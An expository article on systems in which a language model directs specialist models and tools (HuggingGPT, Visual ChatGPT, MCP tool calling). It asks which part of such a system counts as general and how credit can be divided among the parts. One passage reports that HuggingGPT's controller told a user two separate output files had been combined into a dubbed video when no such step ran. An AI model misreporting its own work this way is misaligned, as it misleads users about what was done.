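# Language models that direct specialist models: which part of the system is general, and which parts are narrow

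## What a language-model controller is, and what is in dispute

A language-model controller is a language model that directs other models. It reads a request in ordinary language, decides which models or programs should handle each part, and writes an answer from what they return. In an example from *Visual ChatGPT* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2023), a user uploads a picture of a yellow flower and asks for a red flower "conditioned on the predicted depth of this image", then for a cartoon version of the result. Depth here means how far each part of the scene is from the viewer.

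No single model in the system could do this. The language model, a version of ChatGPT, worked only with text and could neither see the picture nor draw a new one. One image model estimated the depth of the scene, another produced a red flower to fit that depth, and a third changed the style to a cartoon. Each image model takes one fixed kind of input and gives one fixed kind of output, so none of them could have worked out from the user's sentence that the job needed three steps, or what order to do them in.

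The system used three parts to meet the request. The *controller* is the language model that reads the request, chooses what to call and composes the answer. The *pool* is everything the controller can call. In Visual ChatGPT, it consists of 22 image models, all of them *specialists*, or models for one kind of task. The *interface* is everything that carries messages between the controller and the pool. In Visual ChatGPT, it is mostly a component called the Prompt Manager, which describes each image model to ChatGPT in words and gives every image a file name that a text-only model can refer to. The interface also includes the *harness*, the program that runs the controller in a loop, executes its calls and determines what it remembers. Together, the controller, pool and interface make up the *assembled system*. Researchers have not settled on names for these things, and the controller is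 also called an "orchestrator", "supervisor" or "brain".

### Narrow, and two meanings of general

In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay on AI policy, Anthony Aguirre (2025) defines narrow AI as AI that its makers train for a particular task or a small set of tasks, and must retrain for anything else. The depth estimator and a chess program are both narrow in this sense. He defines general-purpose AI as AI that can do a wide range of tasks, including many that nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones while in use.

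His definition of general-purpose AI combines two properties, and a system can have one without the other. The first is *coverage*, the number of different tasks a system can already do. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) lists 24 types of task that its system can take on, from translation and summarization to object detection, speech recognition and video generation. That is wide coverage, and adding a model for another type would increase it by one. The second property is *adaptability*, the ability to handle tasks that nobody prepared the system for. A common illustration is Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to enter a kitchen it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. A robot that can do nothing else might still pass. Its coverage would be tiny, but it would have adapted to a kitchen that nobody could have programmed it for in advance.

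Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, traces the distinction to the founders of the field. In 1968, Marvin Minsky defined AI by a machine's ability to perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy's conception, as later paraphrased, was about machines doing "tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". Chollet sides with McCarthy because a developer with enough training data or built-in knowledge can give a system any level of skill at a known task, so that skill may reflect the developer's effort more than anything in the machine. He therefore distinguishes situations new to the system from those new to both the system and its developer. In an assembled system, the developer includes whoever picked the specialists and wrote their descriptions.

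*Physical AI* (2026), on machines that act in the physical world, makes the same distinction between breadth of skill and the ability to adapt. A machine may have many built-in skills but be unable to adapt, or it may quickly learn new tasks but only of a single kind. Any human demonstrations or manual adjustments that a new task requires count as part of the effort of adapting. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, similarly treats choosing a prompt template for a language model's new task as a form of tuning done by a person.

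Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort existing definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) partly by whether the machine must *do* tasks out of the box or *learn* to do them, and find no consensus. They favor learning because it can be measured by how quickly a system adapts to a new task, whereas testing whether a system can do everything would require an ever-growing list of benchmarks. They would also drop the word "general", since in their view even humans are specialists, and Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

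People who judge generality by coverage also disagree about the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues use two levels, narrow and general, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are.

The flower request is hard to classify as either coverage or adaptability. Visual ChatGPT's task list included depth estimation, image generation and restyling, and Wu and colleagues chose the sequence as a demonstration, so they had anticipated it. But users can combine the listed tasks in sequences the developers never considered. Twenty-four task types allow 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 sequences of three. Many are useless because one model's output does not fit the next one's input, but the rest are still more than anyone is likely to check by hand. It is unclear whether handling a new sequence of familiar steps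 is a modest form of adaptability or just coverage counted by sequence rather than by task.

### From MRKL to tool calling

Early work on such systems aimed to fix specific weaknesses of language models, which were unreliable at arithmetic and had no access to current or private information. *MRKL Systems* (pronounced "miracle"; Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) described a design from the company AI21 Labs in which a router passes each input to one of several "experts", such as a calculator, a currency converter, a database or another language model. Unlike in Visual ChatGPT, the router was a specialized neural network, and the large general-purpose language model was one of the experts, receiving any input that matched none of the others.

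Karpas and colleagues devote most of their paper to the handover to a calculator. They trained a language model to pick the numbers and the operation out of a question and pass them on. After training on one-digit additions alone, the system got additions of up to nine digits right every time. GPT-3, which had no calculator, got about 26 percent of four-digit additions and 9 percent of five-digit ones right. Changing the notation reduced accuracy far more than lengthening the numbers did. When the researchers trained the system on numerals and tested it on numbers written out as words, accuracy fell to about 16 percent. The calculator does not make mistakes, so each failure happened because the language model passed it the wrong numbers or the wrong operation.

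In February 2023 Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, did away with the separate router. Their model, from Meta, wrote its own calls to five tools in the middle of its text: a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search engine, a calculator, a calendar and a translator. It learned when to call them without people labeling examples by the thousand. The researchers had the model insert possible calls into ordinary text, executed them, and compared two quantities:

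- *L*⁺, the model's error in predicting the words that follow when it has both the call and its result
- *L*⁻, the error with no call at all, or with a call but no result, whichever is smaller

A call stayed in the training data only if *L*⁻ − *L*⁺ reached a set threshold, meaning that the result made the following words sufficiently easier to predict. On tests that ask for a missing fact, the trained model beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times its size. It relied almost entirely on the question-answering tool, another language model, which it called in 98 percent of cases. One design requirement was that the language model should not lose any of its "generality" in the process, which presupposes that the generality was already in the model.

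Two systems from Microsoft researchers followed in March 2023. Visual ChatGPT connected ChatGPT to image models. HuggingGPT, a collaboration with Zhejiang University, used a language model to select from the thousands of models that developers share on the website Hugging Face. Both systems used the language model without retraining it and described the specialist models in its prompt.

By 2025 this arrangement had become common in AI products, usually under the name *tool calling*. A model outputs a structured request, a program executes it, and the result goes back to the model. In March 2025, Aguirre described recent systems as a core model together with narrower models, tools such as web search and program execution, and software that connects them. He noted that developers were also retraining models to make better use of these additions. *Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026)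 points to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which lets a model pass parts of a job to subagents.

The reasons for keeping a pool of specialist models have changed. Leading language models now take images directly, so a controller could often do a specialist's job itself, though more slowly and at greater expense. *One Supervisor, Many Modalities* (Saini and Bishwas, 2026) describes a system descended directly from HuggingGPT, in which a supervisor calls on specialists for object detection, text recognition and speech transcription. The paper gives speed as one reason for using them. An object detector needs about 180 milliseconds per video frame, while a language model with vision needs 2.4 seconds.

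Cui and colleagues instead use a pool of nine commercial language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Such models are *generalist tools*, general language models that a controller calls as if they were tools. The controller that distributes work among them has 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Across 13 benchmarks the combination scored 77.0 percent, roughly 16 percent above the strongest agent workflow they tested against, at about a tenth of the cost per query. The layout, in which a small model directs large general ones, resembles MRKL's more than Visual ChatGPT's. They also report a growing body of work in which researchers argue that capability now comes from coordinating many models and tools, not from any one model in isolation.

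### Why the location of generality matters

An engineer can build any of these systems without deciding which part of it is general, but someone writing a rule about general AI will eventually have to decide.

Aguirre argues that the most acute risks come from AI that combines high autonomy (independence of action), high generality, and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He would make developers of such systems liable for harm even when they were not at fault. He would apply milder, fault-based liability where one of the three properties is missing or guaranteed to be manageable. A self-driving car, for instance, acts on its own but only drives, so it would stay under existing rules.

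Keep the Future Human describes generality as "broad scope and adaptability" in its *Executive summary* but as "scope and task breadth" in the body of the essay. If breadth is the test, each new kind of specialist that a company adds to a pool brings the system closer to counting as general. If adaptability is also required, adding a hundred more specialists might make little difference.

Suppose a company connects a controller to two hundred specialists. Each specialist does one thing and looks narrow when examined alone, but the assembled system accepts requests across text, images, sound and video. Aguirre foresees and recommends composite systems of roughly this kind, whose workings people can monitor. In them, no component comes close to AGI, and "only the composite system as a whole" is both highly general and highly capable. He does not claim that every component would be narrow, but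 he accepts that a whole can be more general than any of its parts. A rule-maker therefore has to specify whether it is judging the whole system or one of its parts. The language model, the specialists and the connecting software may each have a different maker, and another company may have put them together.

The abstract of Shen and colleagues has phrases that fit three different answers to which part of the system is general. It could be the language model, which the abstract calls a "controller", because that model interprets requests nobody anticipated and works out what to do about them. It could also be the whole set of "abundant AI models" that the system draws on, because together they can do a range of things that no single model can. Or it could be language as a "generic interface", because a shared medium of exchange lets new models join and existing ones combine.

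## How HuggingGPT, Visual ChatGPT and tool-calling agents carry out a request

Choosing among these three answers requires knowing which part of a system makes which decision. Some decisions are easy to overlook because engineers make them before any user sends a request. An engineer writes a prompt, a list of permitted tasks or a rule for discarding candidates, and it applies to every later request.

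### HuggingGPT plans the whole job first

Shen and colleagues demonstrate HuggingGPT on a request to detect the pose of a person in a picture, generate a new image from that pose and a line of text, and describe the new image aloud. A pose is the position of the body and limbs, which a pose detector typically draws as a stick figure. HuggingGPT handles every request in four stages. It plans the tasks, selects a model for each, runs the models and writes a response.

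In the planning stage, ChatGPT receives the request inside a longer prompt and has to answer in JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. The answer is a list of tasks, each with four fields, or "slots":

- `task` is the type of task, which must come from the list of 24 types that the system supports.
- `id` is a number that identifies the task within the plan.
- `dep` lists the tasks that must finish before this one starts, with −1 meaning that there are none.
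- `args` holds the inputs, which can be text or the location of an image, audio or video file.

The prompt also contains worked examples, each of which pairs a request with a correct list of tasks. The answer in one of them covers the same two steps that open the pose request. With its fields in a different order, which makes no difference in JSON, it reads:

```json
[{"id": 0, "task": "pose-detection",
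  "args": {"image": "e3.jpg"}, "dep": [-1]},
 {"id": 1, "task": "pose-text-to-image",
  "args": {"image": "<resource>-0", "text": "a girl reading a book"},
  "dep": [0]}]
```

Task 0 extracts the pose in e3.jpg as a stick figure and can start at once. Task 1 waits for task 0, then draws a girl reading a book in that pose. ChatGPT writes the plan before the stick figure exists, so it uses the placeholder `<resource>-0` for task 0's output.

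For the full request, ChatGPT produced six tasks. The inputs in this table follow from what each kind of model needs:

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Pose detection | The user's picture | A stick figure |
| Image generation from a pose | The stick figure and the user's text | A new image |
| Object detection | The new image | Labeled boxes with scores |
| Image classification | The new image | Labels with scores |
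| Image captioning | The new image | A sentence |
| Text-to-speech | A description in words | An audio file |

The user asked for one description, and ChatGPT assigned three models to it. In another example, it split a request to describe a photo in as much detail as possible into five tasks, all on the same photo.

The second stage selects a model for each task. Hugging Face hosts too many models to list in a prompt, so HuggingGPT's program first discards every model of the wrong type. It then ranks the rest by number of downloads, which Shen and colleagues think reflects quality "to some extent", and keeps the top few (K in the paper). ChatGPT then receives a description of each remaining model, picks one and gives a reason.

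The descriptions usually come from the models' own developers, who are not neutral. One candidate's description begins "If you already know T5, FLAN-T5 is just better at everything". In one of the paper's demonstrations, ChatGPT says it chose an object detector partly because it had the most downloads, which is the rule the engineers had used to rank the candidates.

In the third stage, execution, the program runs each model without ChatGPT's involvement. It replaces each placeholder with the file that the earlier task produced, and runs tasks in parallel when they don't depend on each other. In the pose example, the three description tasks could run at once as soon as the new image existed. If the engineers have installed the chosen model on their own machines, the program uses that copy, and otherwise it calls the one on Hugging Face's servers.

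In the last stage, ChatGPT receives the request, the plan, the names of the chosen models and their results, and writes the answer. It does this only after every task has finished, so the words the user hears in the pose example cannot come from that answer. They presumably come from the captioning model.

When writing the answer, the language model may have to choose between conflicting outputs from the specialists. In another demonstration, the user asks what animal is in a picture and what it is doing. The classifier's top label is a tiger, with a score of 0.89, but the captioning model returns a sentence about a striped zebra lying on a rock. A third model, which answers questions about images, scores "sitting" highest and "laying down" second. ChatGPT, which cannot see the picture, answers that the animal is a tiger and that it is lying down. It takes the animal from the classifier,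 and for the posture it chooses the answer that matches the caption over the one with the highest score.

No part of the system checks whether the answer matches what the system did. When a user asks for a dubbed video of an astronaut walking in space, the plan contains two tasks, making a video and making speech, which produce two separate files. ChatGPT's answer describes these files as having then been combined into a dubbed video, though the plan has no step for combining them.

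In HuggingGPT, ChatGPT splits the request into tasks, puts them in order, chooses among the final candidate models, and decides what to tell the user. Each specialist determines only the content of its own output, such as where it places the elbows or what the girl in the new image is wearing. The engineers fixed the 24 task types, the four slots, the worked examples and the filter. They also adjusted ChatGPT's word probabilities to favor the curly brackets that JSON needs.

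The worked examples in the prompt make it hard to tell how much of the pose plan ChatGPT came up with itself. One example already shows pose detection followed by image generation. In another, the user asks what an animal in a picture is and what it is doing, and the plan consists of captioning, classification, object detection and question answering. Five of the six tasks in the pose plan therefore have a close precedent in the prompt. ChatGPT joined the two patterns and added speech at the end. The tiger question repeats the second example word for word, apart from the file name, but ChatGPT did not just copy the example's answer, because its plan left out object detection.

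### Visual ChatGPT takes one step at a time

Visual ChatGPT's controller selects one call at a time and receives the result before selecting the next, with no planning stage. Because the controller, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, handles only text, Wu and colleagues have it refer to every picture by a file name.

When a user uploads a picture, the Prompt Manager saves it under a unique file name. It then adds an invented exchange to the conversation, in which the user gives the file name and the assistant confirms receiving the picture. After that, the controller uses the name to refer to the picture.

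The system gives each picture it makes a longer name with four parts: the new picture's identifier, the operation that produced it, the identifier of the picture it came from, and the name of the original. In the paper's example, `image/ui3c_edge-of_o0ec_nji9dcgf.png`, ui3c shows the edges in o0ec, and both derive from the original, nji9dcgf. A model that cannot process images can still get the picture's type and origin from its name.

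Wu and colleagues summarize the whole process in one equation. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

*A*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁺¹⁾ = ChatGPT( *M*(*P*), *M*(*F*), *M*(*H*), *M*(*Q*ᵢ), *M*(*R*ᵢ), *M*(*F*(*A*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾)) )

The small *i* counts rounds of the conversation, and *j* counts steps within a round. The other symbols have these meanings:

- *A*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁺¹⁾ is the next thing that ChatGPT writes, either a call to an image model or the final answer.
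- *M* is the Prompt Manager, which turns whatever stands in the brackets after it into text.
- *P* is the set of standing instructions, for instance to be strict about file names and to use the image models instead of guessing.
- *F* is the set of image models. For each one, the prompt gives a name, the situations it suits, its inputs and outputs, and sometimes an example.
- *H* is the conversation from earlier rounds, cut to a maximum of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).
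- *Q*ᵢ is the user's current request.
- *R*ᵢ is the reasoning so far in this round.
- *F*(*A*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾) is the result of running an image model on the latest step.

Within a round, only the last two of the six inputs change, as the reasoning grows and a new result arrives. Each step runs the same ChatGPT model on slightly longer text.

The flower request takes four such passes. In each of the first three, ChatGPT calls one image model and gives it a file name. The first call uses the name of the user's picture, and the next two use the name that the previous step returned. In the fourth pass, ChatGPT determines that no steps remain and answers the user.

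The Prompt Manager keeps this loop going by adding a reminder to the end of every request, which closes with "Thought: Do I need to use a tool?" Because the question is worded as ChatGPT's own thought, ChatGPT continues by answering it. Each later step also ends with "Thought:", which prompts ChatGPT to decide whether it needs another model. A pattern-matching program reads the reply and either runs the model that ChatGPT named or shows the user the answer. Wu and colleagues added the question because a text model might otherwise invent what a picture shows.

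The Visual ChatGPT paper states that the choice of image model is "entirely made by the ChatGPT model itself". Unlike HuggingGPT, the system doesn't filter the options first. The engineers still had a large influence on the choice through the pool they built. Sixteen of the 22 image models form eight pairs. In each pair, one model extracts something from a picture, such as its depth, its edges or a person's pose, and the other draws a new picture from that and a line of text. One of these pairs handles the first two steps of the flower request. The engineers' descriptions of the models also list phrases that users might type, such as "generate the depth from this image" for the depth estimator.

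The count of 22 depends partly on how the tools are packaged. The tools for removing and replacing an object run on the same two models, and the edge detector is a conventional, untrained algorithm from a software library. Anyone measuring coverage by the number of specialists would get a different total if they counted the underlying models instead of the tools.

Visual ChatGPT could carry out most of the pose request. Its models include a pose detector, a model that draws from poses and a captioning model, but none produces speech, so the user would have to read the description. As in HuggingGPT, each image model determines what its picture looks like. The controller cannot check by itself whether the flower came out red. It could call the model that answers questions about images, but nothing requires it to. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the system needs a separate component to check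 results against what the user wanted.

### Tool calling today

The 2023 systems each had their own format for calls. Visual ChatGPT passed two inputs as one line of text, separated by a comma. Today's tools come with a *schema*, which formally specifies the inputs a tool takes and the type of each.

Many developers now share a standard for this, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Soria Parra and Delimarsky, two of its lead maintainers, recount in *Two Years of MCP Builders* (2026) that work on it began in the summer of 2024 and that Anthropic released it that November. In December 2025 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Its software kits have been downloaded 5 billion times, including more than 4.5 billion times in the past year. Automated systems account for some of these downloads, so the count is only a loose measure of use.

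The rules for tools appear in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the protocol's specification. One of its examples is a weather tool called `get_weather_data`. The schema requires one input, `location`, which must be text. A second schema covers the output, which must contain a temperature and a humidity, both numbers, and a description of the conditions in words. A call goes through these steps:

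1. The harness asks each connected server, the program that offers the tools, for a list of what it has.
2. The harness passes the names, descriptions and schemas to the controller along with the user's request.
3. The controller picks a tool and writes out the inputs, such as New York for the location.
4. The harness sends the call to the server, which checks the inputs and runs the tool.
5. The harness gives the result to the controller, which either makes another call or answers the user.

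Before each call, the controller may write out its reasoning. Yao and colleagues popularized this alternation of reasoning, action and result in 2023 under the name ReAct. The tool-calling loop is essentially Visual ChatGPT's, with schemas in place of the descriptions and the comma-separated text. However, a tool can now return an actual image or sound, so a controller that accepts images can take the image itself as input instead of relying on its file name.

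Errors go back to the controller too. In one of the specification's examples, a tool rejects a departure date because it isn't in the future, and the error message includes this reason and the current date. The controller can correct the date and try again. This works only if the tool's developer wrote a helpful message and the controller can act on it.

The tools need not be AI models. Soria Parra and Delimarsky mention connections to music software, the 3D graphics program Blender, and robots, from robot dogs to industrial machines. HuggingGPT's pool consisted of trained models with one task each, while an MCP pool can include a whole program with hundreds of functions, which makes it harder to say what counts as a specialist.

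The controller has to keep track of things it cannot hold, such as files or a half-finished order. In the version of the protocol released in July 2026, servers no longer store anything about a connection between calls. A tool that needs to keep something returns a label, which the controller has to pass back later. In the specification's example, one tool creates a shopping basket and returns the label `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the controller must include that label when it calls a second tool to add an item. In *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), the maintainers report that this works better than hidden memory, because the model can see the label and carry it from one tool to the next.

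HuggingGPT's placeholders and Visual ChatGPT's file names serve the same purpose, and all three systems depend on the controller to use the right label. The controller sometimes uses the wrong one. In one HuggingGPT conversation, which Shen and colleagues present as evidence that the system keeps track of context, the user asks for an outline drawing of a photo and then for a new image based on that drawing. The second plan, as printed in the paper, passes along the original photo instead of the drawing.

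The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the language model can find and call them on its own. People still make many of the decisions. Whoever builds a tool writes its description and schema, and often has no connection with the company that runs the controller. The application's developer decides which servers to connect. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. A tool can also pause to request missing information from the user.

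Newer systems also keep some fixed rules like those in HuggingGPT's filter. Saini and Bishwas present their supervisor as an alternative to "predetermined decision trees", and it reads schemas that state what must be true before a tool runs, what will be true afterward and how long the tool usually takes. But the system first applies a simple rule to attached files, treating those whose names end in jpg as images and those whose names end in mp3 as audio. If the name doesn't identify the type, the system checks the type reported by the web server. For requests that contain only text, a separate trained router chooses the language model. The user also selects one of three price levels.

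### Calls written as program code

A controller can also write a short program that makes several calls. ViperGPT, a 2023 system by Dídac Surís, Sachit Menon and Carl Vondrick, was an early case. As Shen and colleagues describe it, a language model turns a question about a picture into steps in the programming language Python. The opening of the pose request might look like this in such a system (the function names are made up):

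```python
pose = detect_pose("e3.jpg")
if pose is None:
    answer = "There is nobody in this picture."
else:
    image = draw_from_pose(pose, "a girl reading a book")
```

The variable `pose` serves the same purpose as HuggingGPT's placeholder. HuggingGPT's four slots cannot express the line that begins with `if`, because a HuggingGPT plan is a list of tasks with no conditions. A program can also contain a loop, so one instruction can cover every picture in a folder.

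A controller that writes code makes its decisions before the program runs. It specifies what should happen if the picture is empty before the picture has been checked. The computer then follows those instructions, and the controller cannot intervene until the program ends.

### Planning in advance or deciding step by step

HuggingGPT writes its whole plan, and ViperGPT its whole program, before any results come back, while Visual ChatGPT and the usual tool-calling loop can change the next step after each result. In 2023, Shen and colleagues found it hard to say which approach was better. Deciding step by step takes many calls to the language model, and they warned that one wrong prediction could send the system into an endless loop. Planning in advance always produces a complete plan from a single query, but doesn't guarantee that each step is correct.

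In October 2026, *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues) tested both methods on the same 650 business procedures, which use services such as Slack, Jira and Salesforce. The procedures came from Workato, a company that sells workflow automation and employs several of the researchers. Each procedure had several versions, with different inputs or a failing tool, for example, making 3,220 cases in all. Every controller had the same 64 tools in a simulated environment.

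Under the first method, which the paper calls Global, the controller wrote one complete workflow for each procedure without seeing the details of any case. The workflow could include conditions, loops and error handling, and the same workflow ran on every case. Under the second method, Step-by-Step, the controller saw the details of the case, made one call, read the result and chose the next call.

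The main score, Orchestration Accuracy, is the average of two parts. One measures how closely a run followed the reference procedure, including the tools, their order and their inputs. The other measures whether the run made the right changes, such as updating the correct record. A stricter score, Final Accuracy, counts a run as correct only if both the changes and the final output are right. The table gives both scores for three of the controllers, in percent:

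| Controller | Orchestration, in advance | Orchestration, step by step | Final, in advance | Final, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.1 | 50.8 | 4.3 | 30.1 |
| GPT-4o | 28.1 | 50.1 | 10.3 | 29.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 (with reasoning) | 59.9 | 68.4 | 32.3 | 55.3 |

Deciding step by step was more accurate than planning in advance for every model that Liu and colleagues tested. They emphasize that the gap in Orchestration Accuracy has shrunk by about 79 percent, from 40.7 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 8.5 with Claude Opus 5. On the stricter score, the gap shrank only from 25.7 points to 23.0. Planning in advance rose from 4 percent to 32 on that score, but step-by-step accuracy rose by about as many points. With Claude Opus 5, advance plans made the right changes in 64 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent for step by step, so much of the remaining gap on the stricter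 score must come from wrong final outputs.

Planning in advance takes far fewer calls to the language model than deciding step by step. With Claude Opus 5, advance planning took 650 calls and the step-by-step method took 11,964, about 18 times as many. The ratio is partly due to the test's design, in which each plan served about five cases. A company that needed a new plan for every case would save fewer calls, because the step-by-step method used about 3.7 calls per case.

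Plans made in advance seem to fail mostly in the details of the tool calls. Liu and colleagues let eight controllers revise their workflows after seeing how they had run. The revisions made 641 invalid workflows valid. Of these, 84 percent had originally been readable programs with mistakes in the inputs to a tool or in the references from one step to another. HuggingGPT puts the same kinds of information in `args` and the placeholder. A controller that plans ahead has to specify where an identifier will be in a result that does not exist yet, while one that works step by step can copy the identifier from a result it already has.

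Longer jobs create more opportunities for such mistakes. Averaged over 31 models, the accuracy of advance plans fell from 18.8 percent on procedures with one or two calls to 8.3 percent on those with six or more, while step-by-step accuracy stayed between 45 and 47 percent. Showing the controller the details of a case before it wrote the plan made almost no difference on average across six models.

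Checking the plan as the controller wrote it helped more. In one variant, the controller added one step at a time, and a program accepted each step or rejected it with an error message. The controller received no tool results. Accuracy still rose by an average of 10 points across six models, although it fell for one of them. Training on 3,000 other procedures raised accuracy by an average of 12 points across five models.

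The controllers in this test had less freedom than the one in the pose example. People at the company had already set each procedure, and the task description given to the controller stated any required order, such as getting approval before making a payment. A controller lost points if it reached the right result by another route. It had to translate a known procedure into correct calls, which is a narrower task than working out what an unfamiliar request requires. Liu and colleagues limit their conclusions accordingly, noting that it is often impossible to write a complete workflow in advance in open-ended settings.

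## What it means for a capability to belong to one part of a system

Asking which part of a system is general combines three questions: which parts the system can't do without, which part explains why one system does more than another, and whether a tool counts as part of the system or as something outside that it uses. People who name the controller, the pool of specialist models or the interface as the general part may be answering different questions, and if so, they could all be right.

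A system can depend on one part for a capability while another part explains why its performance varies. MRKL could not do sums reliably without its calculator. But the calculator made no mistakes, so only the language model's handling of the questions explains why some tests went well and others badly.

### Removing a part and replacing a part

A *removal test* identifies the necessary parts of a system by taking a part away and recording what the system can no longer do. Visual ChatGPT could not have drawn the red flower without its 22 image models, or without ChatGPT to choose among them. Removing either stops the request completely, so the test gives no reason to rank one above the other.

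Testing a system by removing one part at a time can also miss a part that matters. If a pool contains two equally good depth estimators, removing either one doesn't reduce the system's performance, but removing both leaves it unable to estimate depth.

A *swap test* replaces one part of a system with another of the same kind and keeps the rest fixed. AgentOrch was a swap test of controllers, since every controller had the same 64 tools. Such a test measures how much the choice of part matters. If every available version is equally good, swapping them makes no difference, even if the system can't work without that part. *Prevention of MS Requires Intervention on the Causes of the Disease*, a paper on multiple sclerosis, similarly separates the causes of a trait that vary from person to person from those present in everyone. Both are causes of the trait, but only the ones that vary produce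 differences between people.

### A fictional system with three parts

A small example with fictional numbers shows what happens when someone tries to divide the credit. A system has a controller C, a set of specialists S and an interface I, and its makers try every combination of them on the same 100 tasks:

| Parts present | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| C | 20 |
| S | 0 |
| I | 0 |
| C and S | 20 |
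| C and I | 25 |
| S and I | 10 |
| C, S and I | 80 |

The controller can answer 20 questions from its own knowledge. Adding specialists doesn't raise that number if the controller can't call them. Adding only the interface helps it answer five more, perhaps because the interface lets it check its work. Without a controller, the specialists and the interface still solve ten tasks by fixed rules, such as sending every mp3 file to a speech transcriber.

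Removing the controller from the full system reduces the number of tasks it completes from 80 to 10, a loss of 70. Removing only the specialists loses 55 tasks, and removing only the interface loses 60. These losses add up to 185, more than twice the 80 tasks the full system completes, because most of those tasks need all three parts and are therefore counted three times.

The *Shapley value* divides the credit without this double counting. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, introduced it in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. Imagine assembling the system one part at a time. Each part receives credit for the tasks it adds when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of these credits over all possible orders of assembly:

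Shapley value of a part = average of (score just after the part arrives − score just before)

Three parts can arrive in six orders:

| Order of assembly | Added by C | Added by S | Added by I |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, S, I | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| C, I, S | 20 | 55 | 5 |
| S, C, I | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| S, I, C | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| I, C, S | 25 | 55 | 0 |
| I, S, C | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 37.5 | 20 | 22.5 |

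The shares now add up to 80. The table also shows why engineers working on the same system might disagree about which part is responsible for its abilities. An engineer who adds specialists to a controller and an interface sees the score rise from 25 to 80, and may conclude that the specialists are responsible for most of what the system can do. Another who connects the interface last sees the score rise from 20 to 80 and credits the interface.

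*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), on training systems of several language models, describes the Shapley value as the unique fair way to divide a joint result. Its uniqueness depends on four conditions: the shares must add up to the total, a part that never adds anything must get nothing, two parts that always add the same amount must get equal shares, and the shares from separate sets of tasks must combine according to a more technical rule.

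These are conditions on a fair division, which need not correspond to any fact about which part did the work. Single parts and pairs account for at most 35 of the 80 tasks, so at least 45 need all three parts. The Shapley value divides 45 tasks equally, giving 15 to each part. No experiment could show that the controller did 15 of them, because no part can do any of them without the other two.

The shares also depend on what counts as one part. Suppose the makers list the interface as two parts, the tool descriptions and the harness, neither of which works without the other. The system behaves as before, but each half of the interface now gets an equal share of whatever needs the whole interface, so the two halves together receive 32.5 tasks instead of 22.5. The controller's share drops from 37.5 to about 32.9, and the specialists' from 20 to about 14.6. Packaging Visual ChatGPT's models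 into 22 tools would affect their shares in the same way.

The example measures coverage by counting tasks solved. The makers would have to test the system on tasks that nobody had prepared it for to find out which part makes it adaptable, and each part's share might then be very different. Successes like the ten that the specialists and interface achieve by fixed rules would probably be the first to disappear.

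### Bricks, mortar and genes

Geneticists had a similar argument decades earlier over how much of a human trait comes from genes and how much from the environment. Richard Lewontin, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), argued that the question usually has no answer. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, one can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. He wrote that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to quantify how much each contributed to a single result.

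The 45 tasks that need all three parts are like the second wall. The Shapley value gives each part a number, but Lewontin's objection applies if that number is read as the amount the part produced. Other rules for dividing the credit would give other numbers, and the system's behavior would give no reason to prefer one rule over another.

Researchers could not determine how much of one person's height came from genes, so they had instead studied how much of the variation in height across a population went along with genetic variation. Lewontin objected that the result describes only the population they sampled. Genetic variation may explain little of a trait because the genes have little effect on it, or because everyone in the population has the same important genes, and the analysis cannot distinguish these cases.

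The same limit applies to swap tests. Suppose, with fictional numbers again, that an engineer tries two controllers with two pools:

| | Small pool | Large pool |
|---|---|---|
| Weak controller | 30 | 35 |
| Strong controller | 40 | 80 |

Replacing the weak controller with the strong one adds 10 tasks if the system has the small pool and 45 if it has the large one. Enlarging the pool adds 5 tasks with the weak controller and 40 with the strong one. If every company used the strong controller, all the differences between their products would come from their pools, and a survey of those products would make the controller look unimportant. The controller's effect would have been visible in a survey done a few years earlier, when some companies still used the weak one.

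Lewontin recommended studying the full table of outcomes for each combination of causes, which geneticists call the norm of reaction. For an assembled system, that means reporting the score of every controller with every pool and every interface, and the number of tests grows quickly. He allowed an exception when a cause has the same effect whatever the other causes are, because then the effects add up and a measured share holds beyond the sample. But he warned against assuming this just because it is convenient, or because a study of a narrow range of conditions found little interaction.

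### Measurements on working systems

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Ming Liu (2026) tested an agent with all 32 combinations of five components that developers often add to a language model. The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and each combination was tested on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require finding and connecting several facts. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer. The model scored 0.047 with no components and 0.210 with all five.

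Ming Liu calculated the Shapley values in the table, and the removal losses are differences between his scores. A negative number means that the component made the system perform worse.

| Component | Loss when removed from the full agent | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.183 | 0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.068 | 0.028 |
| Reflection | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Memory | −0.044 | −0.016 |
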